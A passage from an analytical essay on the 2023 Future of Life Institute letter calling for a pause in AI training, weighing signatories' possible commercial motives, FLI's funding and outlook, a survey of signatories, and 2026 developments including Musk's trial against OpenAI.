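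The Good Men Project, a web magazine, went furthest, claiming that the letter targeted OpenAI and the image-generation company Midjourney and that "all their major competitors signed it". The second claim is wrong, because the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Cohere, a smaller company selling language models, might have gained from a pause, but Aidan Gomez, who ran it, called the pause "not plausibly implementable".

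A few signatories did have ties to OpenAI's competitors. Kahn (2023) named Emad Mostaque of Stability AI in Fortune the day the letter came out, and Reason listed the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna.

| Signatory | Tie to a competitor | Would the pause have covered its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Founder of X.AI | Not at first, since it had none |
| Emad Mostaque | Founder and chief executive of Stability AI | No, they were far smaller than GPT-4 |
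| Victoria Krakovna | Researcher at DeepMind | Yes, any that were more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Early investor in Anthropic | Yes, any that were more powerful than GPT-4 |

Krakovna and Tallinn are the most awkward signatories for FLI because they are two of its five founders. But the pause would have applied to DeepMind and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Mostaque's company could have kept working during the pause, but it was too far behind to catch up. The language models it released that April had at most 7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. Mostaque also said he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

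SFist found it notable that Craig Peters, the chief executive of Getty Images, had signed while his company was suing over the use of its pictures to train AI. Getty was suing Stability AI, whose chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had also signed. It is hard to see what commercial plan the two men could have shared.

### Musk's grievance and his own company

Musk's resentment of OpenAI is easy to document. He co-founded it in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. A week before the date on the pause letter, he complained on Twitter that a non-profit to which he had given about $100 million had somehow become a $30 billion for-profit company. That figure for his donation was well above the real one. In 2026 he took OpenAI to trial over its turn towards profit. He testified that he had told Sam Altman in 2020 that the company's deal with Microsoft made it look "hypocritical",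 according to Lopatto and Robertson's live coverage of the trial for The Verge.

Musk was also starting a competitor. He registered X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter, with himself as sole director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. By mid-April he had bought thousands of expensive processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter, IndustryWeek reported, citing Insider.

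In court, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. He replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. That is a poor answer because news reports led with his name, and readers would have wanted to know that he was about to compete with the company he was asking to stop. Lopatto and Robertson wrote that he signed shortly before incorporating xAI, but the Nevada filing suggests that it already existed.

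But Musk was worried about AI before he had a grudge or a rival company. He called it "potentially more dangerous than nukes" in August 2014. In January 2015, 11 months before OpenAI was founded, he gave FLI $10 million for safety research.

Musk does not seem to have expected a pause. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he told a conference in Paris in June 2023 (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). He said he had wanted to put his view on the record. Max Tegmark of FLI told The Guardian that he had not expected the companies to stop either. If Musk was telling the truth, he cannot have been counting on six months to catch up. But he gave up nothing by signing a letter he expected to fail, so his signature is also weak evidence of how worried he was.

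Musk's conduct afterwards followed the letter's terms but not its spirit. He announced xAI's team in July 2023, before the proposed six months were over. Its first model, Grok-1, was weaker than GPT-4, so the pause would have allowed it. By August 2024 he had opened Colossus 1, then the largest AI computing site in the world, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets.

At the trial, each side questioned the other's motives. OpenAI said that Musk was suing to undercut its growth and help xAI, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*. The judge told Musk's lawyers that, despite the risks, he was building a company "in the exact same space". Musk testified that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether the same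 problem applied to xAI, he agreed that it applied to everyone. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the verdict did not settle the question of his motives.

### FLI's money and outlook

Musk's $10 million paid for FLI's first research programme, which began with about $7 million in grants to 37 projects. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million, more than 60 times Musk's gift. FLI therefore had little financial need to please Musk in 2023, though he was still one of its outside advisers. Early news reports about the letter, relying on the European Union's register of lobbyists, still described FLI as mainly funded by Musk's foundation.

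The suspicion about longtermism came mostly from critics who thought AI companies were already doing harm. Meyer reported that the linguist Emily Bender and the German technology critic Jürgen Geuter both distrusted the letter because FLI had published it. Longtermists hold that future people matter as much as those alive today, and that there could be an enormous number of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, estimated that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by just a millionth of a percentage point would be worth:

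10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

Next to 100 million lives, almost any present harm looks small. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cites, told Reuters that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have.

The case for a pause does not depend on future people, though. If a pause lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected benefit to the roughly eight billion people alive would be:

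(8 × 10⁹) × 10⁻³ = 8 million lives

Someone who didn't care about the far future could still support the pause on those grounds. People mostly disagree about whether the danger is real and whether a pause would reduce it, and they can argue about both without settling how much future generations matter.

The Future of Life Institute was open about its outlook, since its stated mission is to reduce extreme risks from technology. It said in its FAQ that it was "absolutely not" indifferent to present harms, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. That is a fair reply to the charge of indifference, but it does not answer the complaint that a pause on training would do nothing about those harms.

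### Who wrote the letter and why others signed

According to the FAQ, FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. The other signatories, including Musk, had no part in writing it and learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. This is FLI's own account, but nobody seems to have produced evidence against it. Bengio and Russell were university professors with no product competing with GPT-4.

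According to FLI's updated FAQ, the signatories include more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors. Very few of those executives can have run a competitor to OpenAI, because only a handful of companies were training large language models.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signatories why they had signed. For their course paper, *Why They're Worried*, they emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 signatories, mostly in late April and early May 2023, and others filled in questionnaires.

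Almost none of these signatories had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another admitted not having read all of it. But they agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, and they wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.

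Signatories worried about misinformation, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses and the use of AI in war. James Koppel, one of the few concerned mainly with extinction, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, which would be an odd position for someone who had signed the letter to undermine the company.

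Struckman and Kupiec got replies from about a quarter of the people they emailed, and they admit that their sample was very small and biased. Choosing people with public email addresses probably also favoured academics, who were the least likely to have a competing product. The interviews are decent evidence that signatories did not all share FLI's outlook, because people who had signed its letter had no obvious reason to hide their agreement with FLI. They are much weaker evidence about commercial motives, because signatories would be unlikely to admit such motives to two students.

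Some of the names on the early list were false, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun. FLI blamed pranksters who had found the leaked letter, and said it had since improved its checks and the names at the top of the list were genuine. This is believable, since someone trying to fake support would probably not have chosen the president of China. But FLI was careless to accept names without checking them when the letter's authority depended so heavily on who had signed. The signature count was also unreliable. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 signatures, nearly twice the number on FLI's list that May, perhaps because they included names FLI had not yet checked.

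### When a motive matters

People who cannot judge the danger of AI for themselves have to rely partly on what experts tell them, and then motives matter. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much. When an expert warns that the danger is great:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is great ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

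Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that the danger is great, which is odds of 1 to 4. The percentages for each speaker below are invented:

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is great | Chance of warning if it is not | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral expert | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| A rival who gains from the warning | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| An insider who loses by giving it | 30% | 3% | 71% |

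The rival might well be right, but the reader learns nothing from the warning, because the rival would have given it whether or not it was true. So a reader in 2023 could reasonably have ignored Musk's signature and still given weight to Bengio's. The Next Web reported that AI company employees signed the 2026 statement, and their motives are harder to judge. They make their living from the work they want to be able to slow down, but strict rules can also protect established companies from new competitors.

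Motives matter much less when people can check an argument for themselves. FLI claimed that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Anyone can check that claim against the release dates of Chinese models, and the result would be the same if Musk had written the letter alone. Spinellis's proposal for a lower limit also deserves an answer on its merits, whether or not FLI's drafters were hypocrites.

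The same rule applies to the letter's opponents. In the column that BusinessWorld reprinted, Niall Ferguson called AI's defenders heavily invested in it. He was right about Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, had left OpenAI's board that March and had co-founded another AI company, Inflection. Hoffman's interests matter because Ferguson understood him to be asking for trust, and the reliability of a promise, unlike the soundness of an argument, depends on who makes it.

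Ferguson said he had "zero skin in this game". That makes him more believable than an investor, but a witness also needs to know the subject. Someone who cannot tell whether AI is dangerous is about equally likely to warn about it whether or not it is, so their warning is no more informative than the rival's warning.

Bloomberg had an interest in AI too. On 30 March 2023, a week before the editorial, the company announced BloombergGPT, a language model for finance with 50 billion parameters. The editors did not mention the model and probably should have, but the pause would not have affected it, because training it took less than a hundredth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. Bloomberg's interest in AI also does not make the editors wrong, and their claim that six months would do little to halt AI has held up fairly well.

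By 2026 the AI companies asking for a slowdown faced the same charge of hidden motives. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down voluntarily. If they refused, Sacks wrote, everyone would know that their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour them. His accusation is more useful than most of those from 2023 because he named something that would count against it. Anthropic partly met his challenge in November by delaying a training run slightly without any government order. But a company's refusal would not have proved Sacks right, because it might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to go first.

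Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, but that same weekend he endorsed the call by Anthropic's chief executive, writing "Dario is right." Two days later he proposed that xAI, its main American rivals and three or four Chinese companies test one another's models before release, according to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026). He said that competitors would then be "grading your homework". The plan would make good use of self-interest, since competitors have good reason to look hard for faults in each other's models. They also have a reason to exaggerate those faults, so the testers would need to show their evidence to someone who could check it.
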